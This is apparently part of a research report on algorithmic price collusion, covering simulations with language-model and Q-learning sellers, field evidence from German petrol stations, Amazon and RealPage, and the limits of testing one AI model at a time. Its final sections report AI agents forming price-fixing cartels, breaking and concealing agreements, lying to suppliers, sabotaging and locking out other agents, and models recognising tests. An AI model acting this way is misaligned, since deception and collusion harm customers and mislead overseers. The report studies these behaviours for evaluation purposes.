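### Differences in patience, data and algorithm

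Sellers can differ in more than the model they run. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested one difference at a time. Their standard seller was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the market was again that of Calvano and colleagues. They set a seller's patience by writing a discount factor into its prompt, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

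| Two sellers | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 0.67 |

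Keppo and colleagues conclude that tacit collusion between language models is fragile, because most of these differences weaken it and real sellers are likely to differ in several ways at once. Model size was the exception. When one seller ran a smaller model, prices took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, but they were barely lower.

The result on patience is what theory predicts. In this case, the average price in the two uniform markets (1.64) is also a good estimate of the price in the mixed market (1.62).

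For data access, Keppo and colleagues extend the trigger-strategy threshold to a rival that notices a price cut only with probability $\rho$. Cheating then does not pay if

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{(\pi^D-\pi^M)+\rho\,(\pi^M-\pi^N)} .$$

With the profits from the two-seller game, the threshold discount factor is 0.39 when the rival notices every cut, 0.56 when it notices half of them and 0.87 when it notices one in ten. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would not undercut unless its rival noticed fewer than about one cut in 29. The seller without price data could still see its own sales, which fall sharply when a rival undercuts. The threat of retaliation alone therefore can't easily explain why the price index dropped from 0.73 to 0.23. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller without the data chose 1.60 early on and stayed there, while its rival tried 1.65,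 got no response and settled at 1.55.

The Q-learning result may reflect an unfamiliar partner rather than a different algorithm. Keppo and colleagues think the two kinds of program cannot read each other's signals, but they trained each Q-learner with another Q-learner before giving it a new partner, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, frozen Q-learners had a price index of only about 0.13 when paired with Q-learners they had not trained with. The 0.07 here is not much lower, and it is based on the lower of the two sellers' prices in the final round because prices never settled.

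### A higher price with a lower profit

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5 mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, 57 percent above the Nash price. The average fell to 2.00 with one patient and one short-sighted seller, and to 2.09 when one seller could not see its rival's prices. They interpret these results as confirming that differences between sellers weaken collusion.

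The result is the opposite when measured by profit. The patient pair had gone well past the monopoly price of 1.925. When two sellers both charge 2.31, so many customers leave that the profit index is about 0.14. The index is about 0.97 at 2.00 and about 0.83 at 2.09. The differences brought prices down from a level that hurt both sellers and customers to one near the best the sellers could achieve. Lee's GPT-5 nano also drifted above the monopoly price.

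Averaging the prices in the two uniform markets also fails to predict the mixed-market price here. Two short-sighted GPT-5 mini sellers charged only 1.05, so the average is 1.68, far below the observed 2.00. For the same difference in patience, averaging gave a nearly perfect forecast with one model and a poor one with another.

Keppo and colleagues also told the GPT-5 mini sellers to avoid collusion, without saying how. Prices fell to 1.04 for two patient sellers, just above cost and well below the Nash price. That benefits customers, but it is not a return to ordinary competition, because no firm would keep a seller that earns almost nothing. When Garra added a warning to DeepSeek-V3.1's prompt, the warning reduced pricing above the Nash level but did not eliminate it. Deducting expected damages for high prices from the sellers' earnings worked better, bringing prices close to the Nash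 level.

### More sellers

Collusion should be harder with more sellers, and Keppo and colleagues tested this with between two and five copies of their standard model. They compared every price with the two-seller Nash price of 1.47, and report that prices were 22, 36, 11 and 3 percent above it. But the Nash price itself falls as sellers are added. Solving the pricing game separately for each number of sellers gives a different picture:

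| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

With three sellers, the price was exactly the monopoly price. This may be partly luck, since the monopoly price for three sellers is a round number, and models seem to choose round numbers more often. With four sellers, the price was 23 percent above the Nash price for that market, about the same margin as with two sellers. With five sellers, prices never settled, but the lowest price in the final round was still on average 15 percent above the Nash price.

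As theory predicts, adding sellers eventually lowered prices and delayed agreement on them, but not steadily, and prices fell less than the original percentages suggest. In Lee's uniform markets, four sellers still earned near-monopoly profits when they all ran Claude or all ran Gemini. The choice of model made more difference among Lee's four-seller markets than the number of sellers did in Keppo and colleagues' markets.

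Keppo and colleagues' main conclusion is that differences between sellers break up collusion, whereas Lee's is that differences alone do not. Much of this conflict comes from the kinds of difference they tested. Keppo and colleagues mostly removed something that collusion needs from one seller, such as concern for the future or access to its rival's prices. Lee gave all sellers the same goal and information and changed only the model. When Keppo and colleagues did something similar, by pairing a large model with a small one, the price also stayed high.

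Both studies also describe a leader that holds the price up. In Lee's markets, the leader charged slightly more than its followers and earned less. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model led at first but later undercut the smaller one, charging about 1.75 against 1.80, and so earned more. Because this is a single run and they did not test two of the smaller models together, it is unclear how much of the pattern is due to size.

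### The same model with different information

A market can be mixed even when every seller runs the same model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what information each seller receives and how it sets prices. One type of seller receives the full list of past prices, including its rival's, and sets a price every round. Another receives only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it outputs a set of probabilities, which a script uses to draw prices until the next update. This second method is much cheaper because it needs far fewer calls to the model.

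In a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, two sellers of the first type kept prices so high that customers received 15 percent of the total gains from trade. With two sellers of the second type, customers received 95 percent. Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in the market with logit demand, running each version five times. Having the sellers answer with probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full history with a summary cut the price index roughly in half. With all the changes combined, the index was 0.13.

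This agrees with the result on data access from Keppo and colleagues. It also means that testing the model alone is incomplete, because the prompt wording, memory and price feed are as much a part of the seller as the model is.

Hiding information does not reliably bring prices down to the competitive level, however. Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that saw everything with one that answered in probabilities, in the same market, where the cheapest seller makes all the sales. Competitive prices were about 0.11 and the ceiling was 0.36. When both sellers could see each other's prices, the first charged the ceiling and the second often charged just below it, so customers paid 0.356 on average at the end of the run. When the second seller could not see its rival's price, it learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices. The first seller repeatedly raised its price to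 the ceiling and then undercut for a while. Customers paid 0.26, which was less than before but more than twice the competitive price.

In both cases the second seller earned about two-thirds or more of the profit. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest", and Lee's DeepSeek sellers profited from Gemini's high prices in a similar way. Each of these mixed markets ran only once, for 300 rounds, and single runs can mislead. For example, a market of three fully informed sellers cycled between undercutting and raising prices, while a market of four settled at the ceiling, and nobody yet knows whether either result would recur.

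The second type of seller also shows why firms might adopt language models even without collusion. Against four standard learning algorithms, it earned 71 to 72 percent of the industry's profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still learning. Once several firms adopt language models, the models will compete with each other, and the same seller that undercut a slow learner may profit from following a rival's high price.

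## Evidence from real markets and from human players

Firms used software to set prices long before language models could do so. German petrol stations are the best-documented case because they have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time since August 2013. Pricing software that learns from sales data became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study how this software affected margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price.

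### Finding the software in the price records

No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred this from prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the study by two of the researchers, lists four measures of a station's pricing that the software should change: how many times a day the station changes its price, how fast it responds to competitors, and how strongly it responds to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each station, the researchers found the week with the clearest break in each measure. A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two measures had breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were advertising the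 software.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because an ambitious manager might buy the software and also raise profits in other ways. The researchers therefore used an instrument, which is a variable that makes a station more likely to adopt but does not otherwise affect its margin. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office can subsidise new technology and does not base that decision on conditions at one station. Estimated this way, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average.

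The instrument is invalid if a brand changed its pricing policy everywhere at the same time as it bought the software. As a check, the researchers also used local broadband quality as an instrument, since most of these programs run in the cloud. The estimated effects were in the same direction but, in Assad and colleagues' working paper of September 2020, five times as large, which suggests that at least one of the two instruments captures something besides the effect of the software.

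### Margins rose only where every station adopted

Higher margins could mean only that the software predicts demand well. Better predictions would also help a station with no competitor, so the researchers compared stations that were alone in their postcode with stations that had rivals. The lone stations' margins did not change significantly after they adopted the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent where every station adopted it, and did not rise where only some adopted it.

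The pattern has been the same in every version of the study, but the size has changed:

| Version | Test for counting a station as an adopter | Markets | Rise in margins where all adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Two of three habits break within eight weeks | Two stations | About 30%, or 3.4 cents a litre |
| September 2020 | Two of three within eight weeks | Two stations | 28%, or 2.2 cents |
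| January 2021 | Two of three within four weeks | Two stations | 38%, or 3.2 cents |
| Published version | Two of four within four weeks | Two or three stations | Almost 40% |

Assad and colleagues' July 2020 version measured margins over crude oil and the September version measured them over regional wholesale prices, so similar percentages correspond to different amounts in cents. The jump from 28 to 38 percent came before the researchers added a fourth habit or included markets with three stations. The most visible change at that point was the shorter window, which should exclude some stations whose two breaks were unrelated and which therefore dilute the measured effect. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the share of stations counted as adopters stayed at about 30 percent. The exact figure is still uncertain. MSI's 2024 announcement of a talk by Ershov gives 30 percent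 for markets with two or three stations.

The January 2021 version of Assad and colleagues' paper also describes how margins rose in two-station markets. The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Each station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

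The researchers take the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude, as in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues. But their data end in December 2018, so for stations that adopted in mid-2017, the evidence for an increase that starts after a year comes from about six months of prices. The method also partly builds in the faster responses, because response speed is one of the habits it uses to define an adopter. The difference between price cuts and price rises is better evidence because it doesn't follow from that definition.

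### What a trial at one station would have shown

If one of two competing stations had tried the software while the other kept setting prices by hand, the market's margins would not have changed by these estimates. The trial would therefore not have shown what would happen once the second station adopted the software. A trial at a station without competitors would not have shown this effect either, nor would a six-month trial at both stations.

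This resembles the gap between isolated and population-level evaluation, but the researchers could not observe the software itself. Several suppliers were active, including the Danish company a2i Systems, which offered its program to several German brands, and the British company Kalibrate, which sold a similar one. Two adopters in the same town may have been running the same product or different ones, so nobody knows whether the 40 percent comes from towns with one product, towns with more than one, or both. The researchers also had to compare different towns, whereas the simulations could pair the same program with a new rival.

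Errors in identifying adopters could distort the result for partial adoption the most. If the method wrongly counted 10 percent of stations without software as adopters, and the errors were independent, 18 percent of two-station markets with no software would appear to have one adopter, and only 1 percent would appear to have two. The group with one apparent adopter would then include many markets where neither station used the software, which would hide a modest effect of a single adopter.

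### Repricing software on Amazon

Much of the pricing software in online shops does not learn. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) cites a survey in which 44 percent of the companies that sell repricing tools use methods such as fixed rules, and 27 percent of tools are advertised as self-learning. A typical fixed rule is to charge slightly less than the cheapest competitor.

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff (2024) found that sellers who started using repricing tools cut their own prices by 17 percent, and market prices fell by about 10 percent. The suppliers of these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which raise a seller's price at regular intervals to get competitors to follow. Musolff found that these strategies work.

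Suppose one seller's program always charges a cent less than its rival. If the rival also undercuts, the price falls until neither makes a profit. But suppose the rival's program jumps back to $15 whenever the price reaches $10. The first program then raises its price to $14.99, and the two begin undercutting each other again. In Musolff's model, the resetting seller chooses the top and bottom of this cycle. The undercutting seller's minimum price doesn't affect the path of prices, as long as it is low enough.

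The undercutting program would look highly competitive in any test against a fixed price, and it would also have looked competitive in the market when sellers first adopted it. But it helps keep prices up once its rival resets its price. Klein's Q-learners developed similar cycles on their own when using a fine price grid, while on Amazon a person designed the rule that restarts the cycle.

### Sellers that update prices at different speeds

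Pricing software can also raise prices because one seller's software is faster than its rivals'. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Brown and MacKay, used hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers and found that some updated their prices once a week and others several times an hour. A simple model fitted to these data implied that pricing algorithms raise markups meaningfully, most of all for the firms with the best technology.

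Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show how far a fast seller can take this when it commits to a rule in advance. To illustrate with the two-seller market from earlier in the report, suppose seller 1's program reacts instantly, while seller 2 can change its price only once a day and cares only about that day's profit. Seller 1's rule is to charge 1.74 if seller 2 charges 1.925, and otherwise to charge whatever earns seller 1 the most given seller 2's price.

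Seller 2 earns 0.241 if it charges the monopoly price of 1.925. It would earn at most about 0.237 at any other price, because seller 1 would adjust at once, so seller 2 charges the monopoly price purely out of short-term self-interest. Seller 1 earns 0.404, well above the 0.337 that each would earn if both charged the monopoly price. It could earn slightly more that day by dropping its price to 1.662, but seller 2 would then earn only 0.201 and have no reason to keep its price up. Seller 1 therefore gains from letting the program follow its rule.

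Seller 2 is not colluding, because it gives no weight to the future. Brown and MacKay extend the result to a rival that does not know it faces an algorithm, observes only its own prices and profits, and moves its price in whichever direction seems to raise its profits. Against a seller that sets its price at the same time, this rival would learn the competitive price. But a fast seller can lower its own price whenever the rival does, so the rival gains few customers and concludes that lower prices do not raise its profits. A tester who examined this slower rival with ordinary competitors would find nothing wrong.

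Some field evidence supports this account. Brown and MacKay cite a study by Byrne and colleagues of a petrol market in which a legal settlement stopped one retailer from quickly observing and responding to rivals' prices. The study found that unequal pricing speeds raise prices. MacKay (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response*, observes that legal scholarship on pricing algorithms has focused almost entirely on collusion, so it offers little help to customers who pay more because of unequal pricing speeds.

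### RealPage and shared data

The best-known lawsuits over pricing software concern a different arrangement. RealPage sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of them, AIRM and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The government also alleged that the programs contained "guardrails" that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing at meetings RealPage held for its users.

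The government alleges that landlords agreed with RealPage to share data and use software that they knew would align their prices, which would violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The common supplier connects the landlords, as the organiser of a cartel would. An investigator can find such an arrangement by examining one product, because its inputs include the rivals' confidential data.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 and did not have to admit wrongdoing. With limited exceptions, its software may no longer use competitors' non-public data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own case was continuing.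 The federal case against the landlords also continued, and in July 2026 the government proposed a settlement with one of them, Willow Bridge (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026, *Competitive Impact Statement*).

The renters' class action ended in October 2026, when a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants deny the allegations, and the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says the court had not decided who was right. The case therefore does not show how a court would rule on shared pricing software after a trial. It also provides no evidence that independent programs learn to collude.

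### Q-learners against people

Human sellers may already charge more than the Nash price, so it may be the wrong baseline for judging what the algorithms that replace them do to a market. Werner measured this by putting Q-learners and human subjects in the same simple market. Sixty simulated customers buy from the cheapest seller and will pay at most 4. Production costs nothing, and prices are whole numbers. The Nash price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4.

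The subjects played three games, each with new partners. Each game had a 5 percent chance of ending after every round, which corresponds to the Q-learners' discount factor of 0.95. In markets with both human and algorithmic sellers, Werner used a Q-learner that had trained against copies of the same algorithm and no longer learned during play. He selected it on criteria a firm might use: high profit, near-optimal replies and the ability to return to high prices after a disruption.

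| Sellers in the market | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| One person, one Q-learner | 2.61 | 0.54 |
| Two Q-learners | 3.97 | 0.99 |
| Three people | 1.86 | 0.29 |
| Two people, one Q-learner | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| One person, two Q-learners | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| Three Q-learners | 2.26 | 0.42 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with a Q-learner did not significantly change the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. The German petrol markets showed the same pattern. With three sellers, a single Q-learner made the market more competitive, although the evidence is weaker (p = 0.07). Three Q-learners charged more than three people at first, but the people overtook them with practice, and by the third game charged 2.40 on average, slightly more than the Q-learners.

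The frozen Q-learner's rule explains much of this. The Q-learner charges 4 if everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1 in the last round, and it charges 1 in almost every other case. Game theorists call this "win-stay, lose-shift", and it is close to the third equilibrium that den Boer and colleagues found in their two-price game. A person can exploit it by charging 3 whenever the Q-learner is about to return to 4, and 1 in the next round.

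This trick earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds against one Q-learner, an average of 105, while cooperating at a price of 4 earns 120 every round. Against two Q-learners, the trick averages 100 and cooperating earns only 80. Even so, Werner estimates that only 29 percent of people used the trick in either market by the last game. Cooperating was the most common choice. When two people faced one Q-learner, both had to charge 4 in the same round to restore the high price, and they usually failed.

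A different program could reverse the result. Werner cites an experiment by Normann and Sternberg in which one of three sellers followed tit-for-tat, a fixed rule that copies the rival's last move, and the market became more collusive than one with three human sellers. As in the markets that mix language models, the effect of adding one program depends on the program and its competitors.

The comparison favours the Q-learners in one respect, the amount of practice they had. The pairs in the table reduced their exploration so slowly that they still picked 37 percent of their prices at random after 100 million rounds, while the people played 53 rounds in total. When Werner tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, 53 percent of the Q-learners in three-seller markets learned to charge the Nash price. Firms that trained their programs for less time, or chose the settings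 less carefully, might not see the prices in the table.

### How well the field evidence fits the simulations

Of these field studies, only the German one compares markets by how many sellers adopted learning software. Its main result fits the simulations and Werner's two-seller markets. It is much less clear whether the petrol programs learned to punish undercutting. Programs that punish undercutting would match a price cut immediately, but so do the undercutting programs on Amazon, where prices fell when sellers first adopted them.

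The year's delay does not settle the question either. In the September 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues reasoned that programs unable to compete would raise margins at once, while programs learning to collude would need time. But the Q-learners that got stuck at high prices because they stopped trying price cuts also took a long time to get there, so both explanations predict a delay.

Differences in speed are a less likely cause, because the gap in speed between a market's two stations is largest when only one is an adopter, and margins did not rise in those markets. But this argument relies on the finding for partial adoption, the result that errors in identifying adopters could distort most.

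A common supplier is the alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out. Harrington (2024) discusses the German result as a possible effect of a2i's widely adopted software, and points out that frequent price changes leave room for an outside company to develop a better pricing rule than stations already use. If the supplier designed its program to do well among copies of itself, margins could rise where all stations adopted it, even if no program had learned to collude in the market. If the supplier also pooled its customers' sales data, the case would look more like RealPage than the simulations. German petrol prices are public, so a shared supplier would not need confidential data to monitor them, though it might still learn about rivals' sales. Clark and Ershov report no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any software company or petrol brand. They want competition authorities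 to take a census of the software, which would show whether rivals use the same product.

The field evidence supports a fairly narrow conclusion that in one industry, margins rose when all the local competitors appeared to use pricing software, but not when only some did. This is stronger evidence for the concern from the simulations about testing a single adopter than for any one explanation of why prices rise.

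The German market has changed since the study, so a repeat would be run under different conditions. IENE's *Germany's Antitrust Watchdog Wants More Regulation of Oil Market Pricing* reports that by early 2024 stations were changing their prices around 18 times a day, up from four or five a decade earlier. In March 2026, the economics ministry proposed letting stations raise their prices only once a day (Siemroth, 2026). *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) reports fines of up to 100,000 euros under the new regulation. With this limit, two stations that cut their prices in the afternoon might have to wait until the next day to raise them again, so a price war would cost both of them more.

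## What tests of a single model can and cannot show

According to the German estimates, a petrol station that tried pricing software while its neighbour set prices by hand would have seen no rise in margins. Before releasing a model, AI laboratories mostly test it against a task, a user or a scripted scenario, so they too would often miss a high price that depends on a second agent.

### What Anthropic tests before release

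Anthropic reports the results of its pre-release tests in documents called system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, covers catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's safety as an agent, alignment, the model's welfare, and capabilities. Most of these tests examine a single model. Testers ask it for something harmful, plant malicious instructions in material it will read, or give it a hard programming task, and then score what it does.

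The longest part of the alignment chapter describes an automated behavioral audit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test and says it covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic has since added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment testing.

Outside evaluators also often test a single model. METR (2026), an independent organisation, tested how well Claude Mythos 5.2 does AI research and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Testing a single model is sensible here because the question is about that model's ability.

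The contents list of the 5.1 card has only one heading about several agents working together, and it is in the capabilities chapter. It covers a multi-agent version of a benchmark called ProgramBench and a comparison of multi-agent harnesses, the software that connects agents to each other. These tests presumably measure how well a team completes its task. No heading in the alignment chapter is about testing a group of agents, though some scenarios in the behavioral audit may include other agents.

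The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 may have changed this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews a section of the card's alignment chapter under the title "The Anti-Swarm", which suggests that the section concerns groups of agents. Anthropic's practice may also differ from OpenAI's or Google's. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, though a short card may leave out tests that the company ran.

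Another weakness of simulated tests, whether of groups or single models, is that a model may take the scenario for a test and let that influence its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model for signs of this and found them in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. The article criticises the system card for barely estimating how much the model's behaviour changes as a result, or in which direction.

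### Agreements on price in a business simulation

Andon Labs, which has tested several Claude models for Anthropic, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending-machine business. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 included Vending-Bench among the capability tests. The basic version has one business. In another version, called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

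Models have agreed on prices in the Arena since at least February 2026, when Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes deceptive and power-seeking business practices by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as a concerning trend, and reports better conduct by Opus 4.8. The next model, Fable 5, reversed that improvement. It was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that the gap may also reflect Fable 5's much greater number of dealings with other agents.

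These agents negotiated with each other, so this is ordinary price-fixing, not tacit collusion. Someone reading a single agent's messages could recognise the offence. But in a simulation with only one business, the model has no competitor to make the offer to, so a test can reveal this behaviour only if it includes a competitor, real or scripted.

In July 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5 in the Arena with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that, by Andon Labs' count, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week, while it and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut Kimi K3's prices. Opus 5 also started selling wholesale without being instructed to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

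Five days before these results came out, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be correct, since they come from different situations. The Arena differs from the audit in its instructions as well as in having competitors, so competitors alone may not explain the difference. *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, quotes a prompt containing a threat to shut down all but the most profitable agents. Opus 5 also lied to suppliers about better offers from elsewhere, which did not require a competitor. To separate the effects of the instructions and the competitors, a tester would have to keep the Arena's prompt and replace the competitors with scripted ones.

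### The outcome as a function of every policy

The general problem can be put in one line. Let $\sigma_i$ be the policy of agent $i$, including its model, prompt and memory, and let $Y$ be the outcome of interest, such as the average price in a market. Then

$$Y=F(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots,\sigma_n),$$

where $F$ contains the rules of the market and the behaviour of its customers. An isolated evaluation of agent 1 replaces the other agents with counterparts $\tau_2,\dots,\tau_n$ that the tester has chosen, and observes

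$$F(\sigma_1,\tau_2,\dots,\tau_n).$$

This equals $Y$ if the other agents don't affect the outcome, or if the tester knows which agents will be there and uses exact copies of them. Otherwise the two values may match by chance, but the tester can't tell from the test whether they do.

Isolated tests are therefore sound for many safety questions. Whether a model will explain how to make a weapon depends mainly on the model and the person asking. Isolated tests can also measure how easily other agents deceive a model. Anthropic tested this by having a model choose routes from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Using scripted scouts helped because every model faced the same liar.

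A test of a single model can also be useful when the other agents have little effect on the outcome. If changing them can move the outcome by at most $d$, the isolated test is wrong by at most $d$. In the pricing game, $d$ can be as large as the difference between the Nash price and the monopoly price, as it is for a trigger seller. Only experiments can show how large $d$ is for other tasks.

Testing a model against more counterparts helps only to the extent that they resemble the agents it will meet. Against all nine scripted opponents described earlier, the trained Q-learners set prices near the competitive level, far below what they charged with their training partners. If an agent learns or keeps a memory, $\sigma_1$ also changes after the test, depending on which agents it meets.

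### When no single act is wrong

An evaluator who reads transcripts looks for acts that are wrong in themselves, such as lying or breaking a rule. Charging 1.78 for a product that costs the seller 1 is not such an act. The same price would be unremarkable from a shop without competitors. It is harmful here because the rival also charges 1.78 and neither undercuts the other.

The same can happen without prices. Anthropic gave a group of agents a shared system with limited bandwidth and asked each to manage its own queue of jobs. An agent that checks often whether its job can run is being diligent. But when all of them checked about 30 times a second, they flooded the system. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

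Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined whether agents' written reasoning reveals collusion. They tested nine language models in markets of two and three sellers, with all the sellers in a market running the same model. In each of 300 rounds, every seller saw the last round's prices and its own total profit, reasoned step by step and named a price.

Lee and Park wanted to know whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it described what actually drove the prices. In the three-seller markets, they listed which rivals each seller mentioned in its reasoning. They then tested statistically whether each seller's past prices helped to predict another seller's next price. Both lists consist of links from one seller to another, and the structural score compares them:

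$$\frac{\text{links in both lists}}{\text{links in at least one list}} .$$

In the two-seller markets, they also measured an intent gap. They labelled each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral based on its wording, and labelled the price based on whether it was below, above or close to the rival's last price. The gap is 0 if the two sets of labels have the same proportions and 1 if they have nothing in common.

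| Model | Profit index, three sellers | Structural score, three sellers | Intent gap, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.55 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −0.59 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.68 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.57 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

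The ninth model, Gemma 9B, played only in two-seller markets and earned less than the Nash profit. GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning by the structural score and the second-highest profits, so a tester who looked for colluding sellers among those with unfaithful reasoning would have missed it. The correlation between the structural score and the profit index was 0.25 across the 48 three-seller runs, and the rank correlation across models in the two-seller markets was −0.30, but neither is statistically significant.

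The individual figures are less certain than they look in the table. Each model had only six three-seller runs, and with one of the two prompts, Sonnet's profit index averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69. The structural scores also don't match the formula. In five of GPT-5's six runs, both lists contained all six possible links, so its average should be at least 0.83. A higher score for GPT-5 would strengthen the main point. Lee and Park report higher profit indices for two sellers, including 0.98 for Sonnet, but their benchmark profits don't match their stated demand formula, so the three-seller figures are safer to compare with other studies.

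The paper's evidence doesn't establish the claim in its subtitle that monitoring of this kind "cannot detect collusion". Lee and Park never had a monitor read the reasoning and guess which markets had high prices. When the Claude models stated cooperative intentions, they also priced cooperatively, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have identified the coordination by reading those statements. The intent measure can also miss coordination, because it counts two sellers as neutral when both charge the monopoly price in every round.

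The results support the claim that a seller's accurate reasoning is not evidence that its price is competitive. A seller might write that it will stay at 1.80 because its rival charged 1.80 last round, and this could be both true and a full explanation of the decision. To know whether 1.80 is too high, the reader needs the Nash price for that market, which one seller's reasoning cannot provide. Lee and Park therefore recommend auditing prices as well as reasoning.

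### When other agents are part of the environment

A test scenario includes the people or agents the model deals with, so replacing them with something simpler changes the scenario. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic treats the result of a test on covert influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the model had to influence simulated people instead of real ones.

In a study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know at first that the others existed. The task would have been routine for one agent working alone. When three worked at once, copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and the agents began to sabotage each other's work.

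How the conflict ended depended on the model. In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98 percent of the time, usually after they worked out that their instructions conflicted. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the conflict did not end. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployments.

Unlike a high price, sabotage is wrong in itself, and a tester could provoke some of it with a script that keeps undoing the model's work. Scenarios based on real incidents, like those Anthropic has added to its alignment tests, might catch sabotage this way. But a script could hardly show whether two agents would keep escalating or make peace, because that depends on how each responds to the other. Some Mythos Preview agents locked the others out and later restored their access, so a tester who stopped the run early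 would have recorded that they won by force.

### When effects do not add up

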